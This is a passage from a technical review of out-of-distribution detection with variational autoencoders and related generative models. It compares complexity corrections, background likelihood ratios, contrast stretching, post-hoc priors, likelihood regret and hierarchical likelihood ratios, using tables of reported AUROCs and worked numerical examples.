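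| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.564 |
| CIFAR-10 against LSUN | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.315 |
| CIFAR-10 against noise | 1 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.201 | 0.946 | 0.553 |
| FashionMNIST against KMNIST | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.599 |
| FashionMNIST against noise | 1 | 0.453 | 1 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.524 | 0.608 |
| SVHN against noise | 1 | 0.235 | 0.105 |

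The correction fixes the reversals on simple foreign images. It does most harm when the foreign images are more complex than the training data, because it subtracts more from their scores than from those of in-distribution images. For a model trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, it reduces detection from nearly perfect to close to chance.

The choice of compressor matters too. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, PNG gives an AUROC of 0.946 and JPEG2000 only 0.553, but against noise JPEG2000 is perfect and PNG is slightly worse than chance. The score has no numerical settings to tune, and it needs foreign data only if the user picks the compressor by its detection results.

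The results also depend on the VAE. With PNG, Li and colleagues measured 0.757 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.993 on the reverse pair, while Xiao and colleagues had found 0.912 and 0.524. The decoder in Li and colleagues' VAE uses a mixture of logistic distributions for each pixel value instead of a categorical distribution, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why noise can look familiar after the correction

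Under a CIFAR-10 VAE, plain likelihood detects uniform noise perfectly, but the PNG correction lowers the AUROC to 0.032. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the noise images would also flag 99% of the photographs. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of a VAE's likelihoods. They report these averages in bits per dimension:

| Test images | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
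| *Trained on CIFAR-10* | | | |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.12 | 4.05 | 3.57 |
| SVHN | 3.63 | 2.65 | 2.39 |
| Constant images | 2.49 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Uniform noise | 5.98 | 9.38 | 10.17 |
| *Trained on FashionMNIST* | | | |
| FashionMNIST | 3.20 | 3.25 | 2.68 |
| MNIST | 2.18 | 2.10 | 1.51 |
| Constant images | 4.21 | 1.35 | 4.01 |
| Uniform noise | 8.89 | 8.96 | 7.71 |

For the models trained on CIFAR-10, noise lies 1.86 above the photographs under the VAE, 5.33 under Glow and 6.60 under PixelCNN. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the VAE's bottleneck makes it lose some information, whereas the other two models describe every pixel. The FashionMNIST models do not fit this explanation, because the gap between clothes and noise is almost the same for the VAE (5.69) and Glow (5.71).

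Subtracting the compressed lengths shows how a narrow range could reverse the ranking. No lossless compressor can average less than 8 bits per value on uniform noise, so the correction for noise is at least 8. For CIFAR-10, we assume an average PNG length of 5.9 bits per value.

| Model trained on CIFAR-10 | Score of CIFAR-10 | Score of noise |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 4.12 − 5.9 = −1.78 | 5.98 − 8 = −2.02 |
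| Glow | 4.05 − 5.9 = −1.85 | 9.38 − 8 = 1.38 |

Under the VAE, noise now scores lower than the photographs and so ranks as more familiar, while under Glow it is still clearly out-of-distribution. The exact length for CIFAR-10 matters little, because the VAE's ranking is reversed for any length below 6.14 and Glow's is correct for any length above 2.67.

However, the VAE's 5.98 for noise is below this limit of 8, so it cannot be in bits. The 7.71 for the FashionMNIST PixelCNN has the same problem. A correct figure would be at least 8, and PNG stores incompressible data with little overhead, so the corrected score of noise would be about zero or higher. The averages could then be reversed only if the photographs also scored above zero, which would mean that PNG compresses CIFAR-10 better than a VAE trained on it.

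A mix-up of units is one possible explanation. Xiao and colleagues label the table as bits per dimension but call the gaps "nats" in the text. If the VAE's figures are in nats, they convert to 5.94 bits for CIFAR-10 and 8.63 for noise, which are possible values. Subtracting the lengths of 5.9 and 8 bits then gives 0.04 and 0.63, which ranks the averages correctly. Subtracting lengths in bits from likelihoods in nats would give exactly the reversed scores in the table above. We can't tell from the published figures whether this happened.

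Chauhan and colleagues also found that input complexity did much worse against noise for VAEs trained on SVHN, CelebA and CIFAR-10, though with almost the same architecture. Even with the units converted, there is little difference for the score to measure, because a VAE that needs 5.94 bits for images like its training data does no better than PNG at 5.9. Serrà and colleagues had assumed that a trained model always beats the compressor on such images.

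*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applies the idea to diffusion models. It reports that image complexity strongly affects the ELBO terms for low noise levels and proposes a likelihood ratio corrected for complexity.

### Comparing with a background model

A second trained model can replace the compressor. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed this method for bacterial DNA sequences in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A model trained on known classes of bacteria separated them from newly discovered ones with an AUROC of only 0.626, because its likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence. Very different bacteria can have the same share, so it is weak evidence of whether a sequence is foreign.

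Ren and colleagues divide an input into a background part, which follows such general statistics, and a semantic part with patterns specific to the training data. In an image, these might be the backdrop and the object. Nobody has to mark which pixels belong to which part. The method trains a background model p₀ on corrupted copies of the training data and compares the two likelihoods:

S(x) = log p₀(x) − log p(x)

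Corrupting an input means selecting each position independently with probability μ and replacing its value with a different one chosen at random. The right amount of corruption destroys the objects but leaves the general statistics intact. The background model has the same architecture as the main model, optionally with a penalty on large weights.

The subtraction isolates the semantic part if the two parts are independent and both models describe the background equally well. Suppose a photograph's background has a log-likelihood of −1,100 nats under both models, and its object has −150 under the main model and −200 under the background model. A house number's background has −800 under both, and its digits have −250 under the main model and −200 under the background model. The main model gives the house number the higher total, −1,050 against −1,250. The ratio corrects this by scoring the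 photograph +50 and the house number −50.

The result is sensitive to the assumption about the background. If the background model assigns the house number's background a log-likelihood 120 nats lower than the main model does, the house number's score falls from +50 to −70, which makes the house number look more familiar than the photograph.

Ren and colleagues chose the corruption rate μ by testing on a foreign dataset other than the one in the final test. They used NotMNIST for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and grey-scale versions of CIFAR-10 images for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. For the bacteria, they tuned on classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 and tested on later ones. Simulated foreign data can replace the tuning set, and rates between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well in most of their experiments. The method therefore uses some knowledge of foreign data, or at least a guess about it.

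Ren and colleagues used autoregressive models, while Xiao and colleagues tested the ratio on VAEs. It achieved an AUROC of 0.924 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, but only 0.265 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where plain likelihood scored hardly worse at 0.193. Poor tuning is an unlikely cause, because Xiao and colleagues tried rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and kept the best one. Li and colleagues found the same failure on their own VAEs, with AUROCs against SVHN of 0.298 for CIFAR-10 and 0.246 for CIFAR-100.

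Xiao and colleagues explain that the ratio depends on how differently the two models fit individual pixels. A VAE is not built to model individual pixels, and its bottleneck smooths out the background, which weakens the contrast. They did not test this explanation separately, but their results on constant images suggest that the backgrounds do not cancel. A constant image is all background, so if both models fit backgrounds equally well, its score should be near zero, well above the negative scores of in-distribution images. Instead, the AUROC for constant images was 0.470 with the CIFAR-10 VAE and 0.136 with the SVHN VAE. The main SVHN model must therefore fit many constant images much better than the background model does, and SVHN's house-number images are also mostly smooth.

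The ratio detected noise with an AUROC of 1 for all three training datasets. A model trained on corrupted images assigns noise a higher likelihood than the main model does, which raises the score. The method requires training a second model and estimating two likelihoods for every input.

### Removing brightness and contrast

To remove the brightness bias described in the previous section, Chauhan and colleagues compute it for each image and subtract it. Let p*(x) be the probability that the decoder distribution would give x after a perfect reconstruction. The corrected log-likelihood is

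log pᶜ(x) = log p(x) − log p*(x)

Since p*(x) does not depend on the latent vector, it can be computed once for each image and subtracted from the usual importance-weighted estimate. The VAE doesn't have to be retrained.

For a Bernoulli decoder, log p*(x) is the brightness formula from the previous section, summed over the pixels. A continuous Bernoulli decoder outputs a parameter λ that differs from the mean pixel value, so Chauhan and colleagues search numerically for the λ that maximizes the likelihood of each pixel value. This analytical version uses only the formula for the decoder distribution and requires no image data.

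The analytical correction is always zero for a categorical decoder, so Chauhan and colleagues measure the trained decoder's bias instead. The algorithmic version encodes and decodes every training image and records the probability the decoder gives to each pixel's true value. It averages these probabilities for each of the 256 values in each colour channel, then takes the logarithm of each average. The resulting table gives the correction for each pixel of a new image.

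For example, suppose the decoder gives the true value an average probability of 0.5 for black pixels and 0.1 for mid-grey ones. The table then contains log 0.5 = −0.69 and log 0.1 = −2.30. If a black pixel's true value gets probability 0.5 and a mid-grey pixel's gets 0.1, both pixels have a corrected log-likelihood of 0, because the decoder has predicted each as well as it usually does for that brightness. Only pixels that it predicts better or worse than usual affect the score.

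The other half of the method is contrast stretching, a standard step in image processing. For each image, let P₅ and P₉₅ be the values below which 5% and 95% of its pixel values lie. Every value x becomes

min( max( 0, (x − P₅)/(P₉₅ − P₅) ), 1 )

If P₅ = 0.3 and P₉₅ = 0.7, a value of 0.4 becomes 0.25 and a value of 0.2 becomes 0. Differences between neighbouring pixels grow by a factor of 2.5. This probably helps with low-contrast foreign images because it also enlarges their fine texture, which makes them harder to predict. SVHN has a smaller pixel variance than CIFAR-10, so stretching should lower its likelihood more. (The formula fails for an image of one uniform grey, whose two percentiles are equal.)

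Chauhan and colleagues evaluated the method on nine datasets in two groups:

- The grey-scale datasets were MNIST, FashionMNIST, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and Sign Language MNIST (hand gestures).
- The colour datasets were SVHN, CelebA, CompCars (cars seen by traffic cameras), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-10.

They tested each VAE on the other datasets in its group and on uniform noise, which makes 16 grey-scale and 25 colour pairs. They trained every model six times, from three random initializations on each of two training-validation splits, and averaged the results.

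The corrected likelihood had a higher AUROC than the plain one on nearly every pair. Chauhan and colleagues report average improvements of up to about 70% for the grey-scale VAEs and roughly 10 to 40% for the colour VAEs. With the CelebA model, the AUROCs on everything except noise rose from 0.47–0.79 to 0.85–0.88. The improvement held for both the analytical version, with a continuous Bernoulli decoder, and the algorithmic version, with a categorical decoder. These comparisons measure the two steps together, because the corrected scores used stretched images for both training and testing.

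Separate experiments showed that stretching was essential for high accuracy, particularly on colour images. It helped even when applied only to the test images of a VAE trained on unstretched ones. Histogram equalization, another way to standardize contrast, worked about as well. Varying the brightness and contrast of the training images, so that the VAE might learn to ignore these differences, was less effective.

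Computing the score takes one pass through the VAE and was up to 100 times faster than computing the competing scores. But results on CIFAR-10 remained relatively poor. Chauhan and colleagues suspect that a VAE's likelihood suits datasets in which the objects always appear in the same position, such as centred faces or cars, because the model has to reproduce every pixel in its place. The objects in CIFAR-10 appear in many different positions. If this explanation is right, the method would suit medical scans, which follow a fixed layout, but the researchers did not test any.

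Both steps treat brightness and contrast as irrelevant to whether an image is foreign. This is reasonable for telling digits from clothes, but not for detecting a failing camera sensor that produces washed-out pictures. Stretching would restore much of the contrast and could hide the fault.

### Fitting the prior after training

Li and colleagues combine two corrections in a score called Resultant. The first, the post-hoc prior, deals with a prior that fits the codes of foreign images better than those of the training images. After training the VAE, they encode the whole training set and fit a new distribution q̂(z) to the codes. A recurrent neural network predicts a Gaussian for each latent coordinate from the coordinates before it, so q̂ can represent clusters and correlations that the standard Gaussian prior cannot. The new distribution then replaces the prior in the KL term:

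PHP(x) = average of log p(x|z) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ q̂(z) )

The encoder and decoder stay the same, so the result is the ordinary ELBO of a VAE with a better prior. Its average over the training data rises by KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ) − KL( q(z) ‖ q̂(z) ), where q(z) is the distribution of the training codes. This is the only correction discussed here that still gives a lower bound on a log-likelihood, and it uses only the training data.

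The second correction adjusts for entropy with a crude compressor based on singular value decomposition, which approximates an image by a sum of simple patterns. Li and colleagues choose a typical number of patterns for the training data, n_id, and note the approximation error that remains. For a new image, they count how many patterns n are needed to get below that error. The complexity term is

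C(x) = n/n_id if n < n_id, and C(x) = (2n_id − n)/n_id otherwise

With n_id = 20, an image that needs 20 patterns gets C = 1, images that need 10 or 30 get 0.5, and one that needs 40 gets 0. C falls when an image is either simpler or more complex than the training data, whereas Serrà and colleagues' correction grows with complexity without limit, which is why it can make noise look in-distribution.

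The complete score, with the sign that makes higher values more likely OOD, is

S(x) = −PHP(x) − s · C(x)

The scale s is the average of −PHP over the training data divided by the average of C. It gives the complexity term great weight. For example, Xiao and colleagues' VAE averages 4.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, or about 8,800 nats per image, and SVHN's advantage under that VAE is about 1,040 nats. At that scale, an image that needs three patterns fewer than the typical 20 would score at least 1,300 nats lower, more than enough to cancel the advantage. The final ranking can therefore depend mostly on the pattern count.

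Li and colleagues tested each part separately and then both together. The AUROCs are averages over five runs:

| Dataset pair | Likelihood | Post-hoc prior only | Entropy calibration only | Resultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.249 | 0.396 | 0.878 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.077 | 0.244 | 0.818 | 0.883 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.235 | 0.897 | 0.341 | 0.992 |
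| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.756 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-100 | 0.331 | 0.689 | 0.737 | 0.755 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.572 | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.712 |
| CIFAR-100 against CelebA | 0.582 | 0.650 | 0.724 | 0.748 |

Both parts and the combination reach 0.999 on the three reverse pairs where likelihood already does (SVHN against CIFAR-10, SVHN against CIFAR-100 and MNIST against FashionMNIST). The combination thus avoids the drop in performance that input complexity caused on SVHN against CIFAR-10 with Xiao and colleagues' VAE.

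The new prior and the entropy calibration correct different failures. The new prior accounts for most of the improvement on FashionMNIST against MNIST, which suggests that the latent codes of digits fall where the old prior assigns too much density. On the SVHN pairs, the new prior improves the AUROC but leaves the ranking reversed, so those pairs need the entropy calibration. This agrees with the previous section's rough estimate that a badly fitting prior has too small an effect to explain the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 by itself.

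The calibration alone barely helps on FashionMNIST against MNIST, scoring 0.341, although digits are simpler than clothes. Subtracting the PNG length scores 0.990 on this pair with Li and colleagues' own VAEs. PNG length evidently reflects a difference in complexity that pattern counts do not capture, so the choice of compressor matters for this method too.

In further tests of the CIFAR-10 VAE, the combination raises the AUROC from 0.378 to 0.818 for a collection of textures and from practically zero to 0.801 for constant images. The AUROC reaches 0.993 for noise, but for traffic signs it rises only from 0.395 to 0.530, which is close to chance.

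The design of the complexity term does not guarantee that training images have a higher average C than foreign ones, although Li and colleagues argue that it does and that the term therefore cannot hurt on average. C is highest for an image that needs exactly n_id patterns, and training images vary around that number, so their average C is below 1. If every image in a foreign dataset needed exactly n_id patterns, its average would be 1, and the correction would make that dataset look more familiar. The calibration relies on the assumption that foreign images differ from the training data in complexity, which is plausible for constant images and noise but much less so for two collections of photographs.

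### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

For flows, Kim and Yoon change the entropy of the images, rather than subtracting an estimate of it, by adding the similarity-dependent noise described in the previous section. The noise has standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ), where λ is the highest cosine similarity between the test image and any training image, measured on the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet. An image with similarity 0.9 therefore gets noise with standard deviation 0.04, and one with similarity 0.5 gets noise with standard deviation 0.2.

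The method detects foreign images very well, with an AUROC of 0.992 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But the similarity λ alone reaches 0.995 on that pair, and it matches or beats the full method on nine of the ten pairs in the study. Kim and Yoon present their result as evidence that entropy drives the flow's likelihood, and do not claim to surpass λ.

To test whether the flow helps when the similarity is less reliable, they replaced λ with random numbers that separated the two datasets with an AUROC of only about 0.76. The full method then reached 0.816 on SVHN against CIFAR-10, so the flow did contribute something. But the plain likelihood of the same type of flow reaches 0.997 on that pair. When the similarity measure is poor, the added noise hides most of what the likelihood could otherwise detect.

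This method also builds in far more knowledge of images than the others. The network that controls the noise was trained on ImageNet, which contains a huge variety of photographs, including many animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10. Its training therefore covered much of what was missing from the flow's training data. The same procedure would work with a VAE's ELBO in place of the flow's likelihood, but Kim and Yoon tested it only on flows.

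## What is gained by comparing two likelihood estimates for the same input?

The corrections in the previous section need something besides the trained VAE, such as a compressor, a second model or a new prior. Likelihood regret and the hierarchical likelihood ratio use only the VAE. Each takes the difference between two estimates of the same image's log-likelihood.

### What the subtraction removes

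The ELBO uses the encoder's distribution, but the identity behind it holds for any distribution r(z) over the latent vectors. Each r gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

bound(r) = log p(x) − KL( r(z) ‖ p(z|x) )

If we compute this bound with two distributions, r₁ and r₂, for the same image and the same decoder, the difference is

bound(r₁) − bound(r₂) = KL( r₂ ‖ p(z|x) ) − KL( r₁ ‖ p(z|x) )

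The log-likelihood cancels. What remains is how much worse r₂ approximates the posterior than r₁ does.

The cancellation deals with two of the problems described earlier. The brightness correction of Chauhan and colleagues subtracts a quantity that depends only on the image, so it would lower both bounds equally and leave their difference unchanged. Changing the images' coordinates also shifts both bounds by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same, as Le Lan and Dinh require of an ideal method.

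But the log-likelihood is sometimes useful. With a model trained on SVHN, it detects CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, and a score in which the log-likelihood cancels can't use that information directly. The formula also doesn't guarantee that the difference is larger for out-of-distribution images, since that depends on the choice of r₁ and r₂.

### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues take the trained encoder's distribution as r₂ and a distribution fitted to the one test image as r₁. The procedure for each image is:

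1. Estimate the log-likelihood with the trained encoder.
2. Freeze the decoder and adjust the encoder's distribution by gradient ascent to raise the ELBO of this image alone.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the adjusted distribution.
4. Subtract the first estimate from the second, and restore the trained encoder before the next image.

If q is the trained encoder's distribution for the image and q̂ the adjusted one, the score is

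LR(x) = ELBO(x; q̂) − ELBO(x; q)

The encoder has learned to do well on the training images on average, so there should be little room for improvement on a similar image, but there may be a lot on an unfamiliar one. The term "regret" comes from online learning, where it means how much better the best choice in hindsight would have done than the choice actually made.

Xiao and colleagues interpret the score as the logarithm of a ratio between two likelihoods. Strictly, the likelihood doesn't change, because p(x) depends only on the prior and the decoder, and both stay fixed. Only the bound rises. The general formula gives

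LR(x) = KL( q ‖ p(z|x) ) − KL( q̂ ‖ p(z|x) )

The subtracted term is the smallest error that any distribution of the encoder's form can have on this image, if the optimization finds the best one. Regret is therefore the avoidable part of the encoder's error. The idea of refitting an encoder to individual inputs predates the score. Havtorn and colleagues credit it to two 2018 papers, one by Cremer and colleagues and one by Mattei and Frellsen.

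### An example with one latent variable

Suppose z has a standard Gaussian prior and the decoder gives x a Gaussian distribution with mean z and variance 1. The posterior is then Gaussian with mean x/2 and variance 1/2. Suppose also that the encoder always outputs the right variance, but outputs a mean of 1 whenever the right mean is larger than 1, because larger means were rare in training. Otherwise it outputs the right mean.

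At x = 1, the posterior mean and the encoder's output are both 0.5, so the regret is 0. At x = 6, the posterior mean is 3 but the encoder outputs 1. Two Gaussians with the same variance σ² and means a distance d apart have a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²), which here is 2²/(2 × ½) = 4 nats. Re-optimizing the mean removes this error, so the regret is 4 nats.

An encoder without the limit outputs the exact posterior everywhere, so its regret is 0 at both points and cannot flag x = 6 as unusual. Plain likelihood would flag it. Under the model, x has variance 2, so 6 is more than four standard deviations from the mean, and its log-likelihood is 8.75 nats lower than that of x = 1.

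Both versions of the model define the same distribution over x. Regret depends on how well the encoder generalizes, so a better encoder can make regret a worse detector. Training the encoder on a wider range of images while keeping the decoder fixed would leave the likelihoods unchanged but would probably reduce the regret on those additional images.

### Better likelihood estimates shrink the regret

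The definition of regret uses ELBOs, but Xiao and colleagues' algorithm optimizes the ELBO and then computes both estimates with K importance samples. They do not state the value of K, which matters a great deal. If the weights are bounded, both estimates approach log p(x) as K grows, so their difference approaches zero.

In the example, the re-optimized distribution at x = 6 equals the posterior, so every weight equals p(x) and the estimate is exact for any number of samples K. The estimate from the limited encoder is 4 nats too low with one sample and about 2.9 nats too low with two. The variance of its weights is about 2,980 times the square of their mean, so removing nearly all of the remaining gap would take thousands of samples. A moderate K therefore weakens the score but does not eliminate it, while a much larger K, chosen to make the likelihoods more accurate, removes the error that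 the score measures.

The number of optimization steps also matters. Xiao and colleagues tried two versions of the second step. One adjusts all the encoder's weights for 100 optimizer steps. The other keeps the network fixed and adjusts only the mean and variance it has output for this image, for 300 steps. Both use Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. An Adam step usually changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate, so 300 steps can move a latent mean by only about 0.03. In the example, moving the mean from 1 to 1.03 gains 0.12 nats instead of 4. With these settings, the second version probably measures how steeply the ELBO rises near the encoder's output, not how far it could rise in total. Adjusting the whole encoder can shift the output much further, because small changes to many weights add up.

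### How well regret detects foreign images

The table gives the AUROCs Xiao and colleagues report for the version that adjusts the whole encoder, with one column per training dataset.

| Foreign test images | VAE trained on CIFAR-10 | VAE trained on FashionMNIST | VAE trained on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.998 | 0.988 | 1 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.991 | – | 1 |
| SVHN | 0.875 | 1 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 0.997 | 0.924 |
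| KMNIST | – | 0.994 | – |
| NotMNIST | – | 0.999 | – |
| Constant images | 0.974 | 1 | 1 |
| CelebA | 0.714 | – | – |
| LSUN | 0.691 | – | – |
| Uniform noise | 0.994 | 1 | 1 |

None of these rankings is reversed. On the same VAEs, plain likelihood scored 0.008 on CIFAR-10 against MNIST and 0.213 on SVHN against constant images. Of the corrections that Xiao and colleagues tested on these models, only regret had no severe failures.

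Likelihood regret has high AUROCs on the simplest images, but it still makes many errors on other datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, a threshold that detects 80% of SVHN images also flags 18% of CIFAR-10 images. At the same detection rate, the false positive rates are 37% for CelebA and 46% for LSUN, which are far too high for most uses. Subtracting the PNG length did better than regret on SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.912. After training on SVHN, regret detects CIFAR-10 less well than plain likelihood does, with an AUROC of 0.924 against 0.982.

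Adjusting only the mean and variance gave somewhat lower AUROCs on most pairs, such as 0.843 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 0.640 for CIFAR-10 against LSUN and 0.842 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues suggest that, for in-distribution images, adjusting the network restricts the movement of the latent variables more than adjusting the mean and variance directly. Another reason may be that the direct version can cover only a very short distance.

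Changing β, the weight of the KL term in training, made little difference. For values between 0.1 and 10, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN stayed between 0.835 and 0.873. Network size mattered more. The AUROC on that pair fell from 0.868 with a quarter of the original number of channels to 0.814 with twice the original number and 0.790 with four times the original number. Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. An encoder that fits the training images too closely makes larger errors on new images of the same kind, which raises their regret. However, the larger networks did better on CelebA, with AUROCs of 0.793 and 0.753.

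### Why the decoder has to stay frozen

If the optimization may change the decoder too, the likelihood itself changes and no longer cancels. Xiao and colleagues tested this by adjusting the encoder and decoder together for each image:

| Dataset pair | Likelihood | Regret, encoder only | Regret, encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.201 | 0.988 | 0.124 |
| FashionMNIST against noise | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
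| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.195 |
| CIFAR-10 against LSUN | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.468 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.488 |
| CIFAR-10 against constant images | 0.258 | 0.974 | 0.322 |
| CIFAR-10 against noise | 1 | 0.994 | 0.002 |

Adjusting the decoder alone also failed, with an AUROC of 0.189 on FashionMNIST against MNIST. Xiao and colleagues explain that a free decoder can overfit any image, in-distribution or not. When the decoder is frozen, the bottleneck limits what the optimization can achieve.

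The table is consistent with this explanation, except for noise. If a categorical decoder could learn to reproduce an image perfectly, its final log-likelihood would be nearly 0, and the gain would be close to −log p(x), the plain likelihood score. On the four CIFAR-10 pairs without noise, the AUROCs are close to those of plain likelihood. A noise image has no pattern that the networks could learn in a limited number of steps, so its gain is probably small, and it ranks as more familiar than almost any photograph.

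### The cost of optimizing for each image

Xiao and colleagues report that computing regret took less than 0.3 seconds per image on average, which they describe as comparable to the time for an importance-weighted likelihood estimate. At that rate, 10,000 images would take less than 50 minutes.

Havtorn and colleagues object that refitting the encoder takes a lot of computation for large hierarchical VAEs, and that the method cannot process images in batches because each needs its own optimization. The second objection applies mainly to the version that changes the network. When only the means and variances change, each image has its own, so a computer can optimize them for many images in parallel.

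### The hierarchical likelihood ratio

A hierarchical VAE offers a second way to compute two bounds without any optimization. Havtorn and colleagues take the ordinary ELBO as one of them. For the other, they use a bound that Maaløe and colleagues introduced with the BIVA model in 2019. It draws only the upper latent layers from the encoder and lets the model fill in the k lowest layers from the prior, given the layers above them:

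L>k(x) = average of log[ p(x|z) · p(z_upper) / q(z_upper|x) ]

The lower layers have no term of their own because their samples already come from their prior. Like the ELBO, the expression is a lower bound on log p(x), and with k = 0 it is the ELBO. A larger k usually gives a looser bound because the lower layers no longer receive information about this image from the encoder. Havtorn and colleagues always found the ELBO to be higher, though this need not hold in general.

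The score is the difference:

LLR>k(x) = ELBO(x) − L>k(x)

In the general formula, r₁ is the encoder's distribution and r₂ combines the encoder for the upper layers with the prior for the lower ones. The log-likelihood cancels again, leaving

LLR>k(x) = KL( p(z_lower|z_upper) q(z_upper|x) ‖ p(z|x) ) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

Havtorn and colleagues also replace the ELBO with an importance-weighted estimate. As the number of samples grows, this estimate approaches log p(x) and the subtracted KL term goes to zero. The other term remains because L>k is deliberately kept a loose bound. More samples therefore improve this score, whereas they drive likelihood regret to zero.

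### Why the ratio stresses high-level features

In a model with two layers, z₁ at the bottom and z₂ at the top, the terms for the top layer are nearly the same in both bounds and cancel. What is left is approximately

- the average of log p(x|z₁) with z₁ from the encoder,
- minus the average of log p(x|z₁) with z₁ from the prior given z₂,
- minus the average of log q(z₁|x) − log p(z₁|z₂), the cost of moving the bottom layer away from what the top layer predicts.

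The score is large when the top layer's description leads to the wrong details, so that the model needs detailed information in the bottom layer to reproduce the image. If the model was trained on clothes, the top layer predicts most of a shirt's details correctly, but it predicts details of clothing for a handwritten digit too. Havtorn and colleagues attribute the failure of likelihood to general-purpose low-level features that let the model copy the digit well. With this score, those same features raise the digit's score.

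The average bounds that Havtorn and colleagues published show the effect. The figures are in bits per dimension, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood bound. The last two columns give the second and third columns minus the first.

| Model and test images | Likelihood | Bound, k = 1 | Bound, k = 2 | Difference, k = 1 | Difference, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hierarchical VAE trained on FashionMNIST* | | | | | |
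| FashionMNIST | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.579 | 0.056 | 0.159 |
| MNIST | 0.317 | 0.601 | 0.881 | 0.284 | 0.564 |
| *Hierarchical VAE trained on CIFAR-10* | | | | | |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.74 | 17.8 | 54.3 | 14.1 | 50.6 |
| SVHN | 2.62 | 10.2 | 64.0 | 7.6 | 61.4 |
| *BIVA trained on CIFAR-10* | | | | | |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 8.74 | 19.7 | 5.3 | 16.2 |
| SVHN | 2.35 | 6.62 | 25.1 | 4.3 | 22.8 |

When the bottom layer is drawn from the prior (k = 1), the likelihood estimate falls by 0.056 bits per dimension for the clothes, or 44 bits over 784 pixels, and by 223 bits for the digits. On the colour images, k = 1 puts the averages in the wrong order, with a smaller fall for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. The fall is larger for SVHN only with k = 2, apparently because the layer just above the bottom still describes house numbers well enough in these models. The method therefore needs a good choice of k, which Havtorn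 and colleagues made using the AUROC on each out-of-distribution dataset.

As they say, the formula for the ratio measures divergence only in the latent space, but the posterior in it depends on the decoder, so errors in pixel values still affect the result. With k = 2, the ordinary model trained on CIFAR-10 needs more than 50 bits per dimension for images like those it was trained on, although a uniform guess over 256 values would need only 8. Most of the score on colour images therefore comes from bad reconstruction, and properties such as contrast could still influence it.

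### Results of the ratio

On FashionMNIST against MNIST, Havtorn and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.964 for the difference between the two estimates with one importance sample, and 0.984 with 250. The plain ELBO scored 0.268 on the same model. The looser bound alone scored 0.593 for k = 1 and 0.712 for k = 2, so much of the gain comes from the subtraction.

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the ratio scored 0.811 with the ordinary hierarchical VAE and 0.891 with BIVA. At the threshold that catches 80% of the house numbers, the false positive rates were 39% and 17%. The better result requires a much larger model, which trained for about a week on a single graphics card, compared with two days for the ordinary model. Havtorn and colleagues also applied the input complexity correction to the ordinary hierarchical VAE, and it scored 0.833 on the same pair, slightly above their own ratio's 0.811.

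They tested further pairs with 1,000 importance samples, including some with inverted grey scale.

| Dataset pair | ELBO | Hierarchical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against KMNIST | 0.690 | 0.974 |
| FashionMNIST against NotMNIST | 0.916 | 0.998 |
| FashionMNIST against inverted Omniglot | 0.261 | 0.954 |
| FashionMNIST against inverted SmallNORB | 0.965 | 0.941 |
| MNIST against inverted Omniglot | 0.862 | 0.944 |
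| MNIST against inverted SmallNORB | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.939 |

The result on inverted Omniglot is particularly useful because inverting the grey scale was enough to turn a good ELBO score into a reversed one, while the ratio stays above 0.95 on both versions. The ratio scores slightly lower than the ELBO on pairs where the ELBO was already excellent, as likelihood regret does on SVHN against CIFAR-10.

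Fully evaluating the ratio takes one pass through the networks for each choice of k, with no gradient steps, and works on batches that mix in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. But the ratio requires a hierarchical VAE whose lower layers have a prior that depends on the upper ones. *Learning Hierarchical Features with Joint Latent Space Energy-Based Prior* (2023) notes that the ratio is hard to apply directly to hierarchies whose levels are separated by the generator's architecture. The paper uses an unnormalized log-posterior as the score for its own model of that kind and reports an AUROC of 0.897 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, compared with 0.199 for a similar model without the energy-based prior and 0.984 for the ratio.

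### Layers that ignore the image

The ratio also works only if the upper layers contain information about the image. Hierarchical VAEs often suffer from posterior collapse, where the encoder's distribution for a layer stays close to the prior whatever the input. The model then generates and reconstructs images using only its lower layers. If the top layers have collapsed, L>k reflects an average training image and no longer measures how well the upper layers describe the input. Havtorn and colleagues tried to prevent this with skip connections, which pass information around individual layers, and with a training objective that doesn't penalize the first 2 nats of information in each layer.

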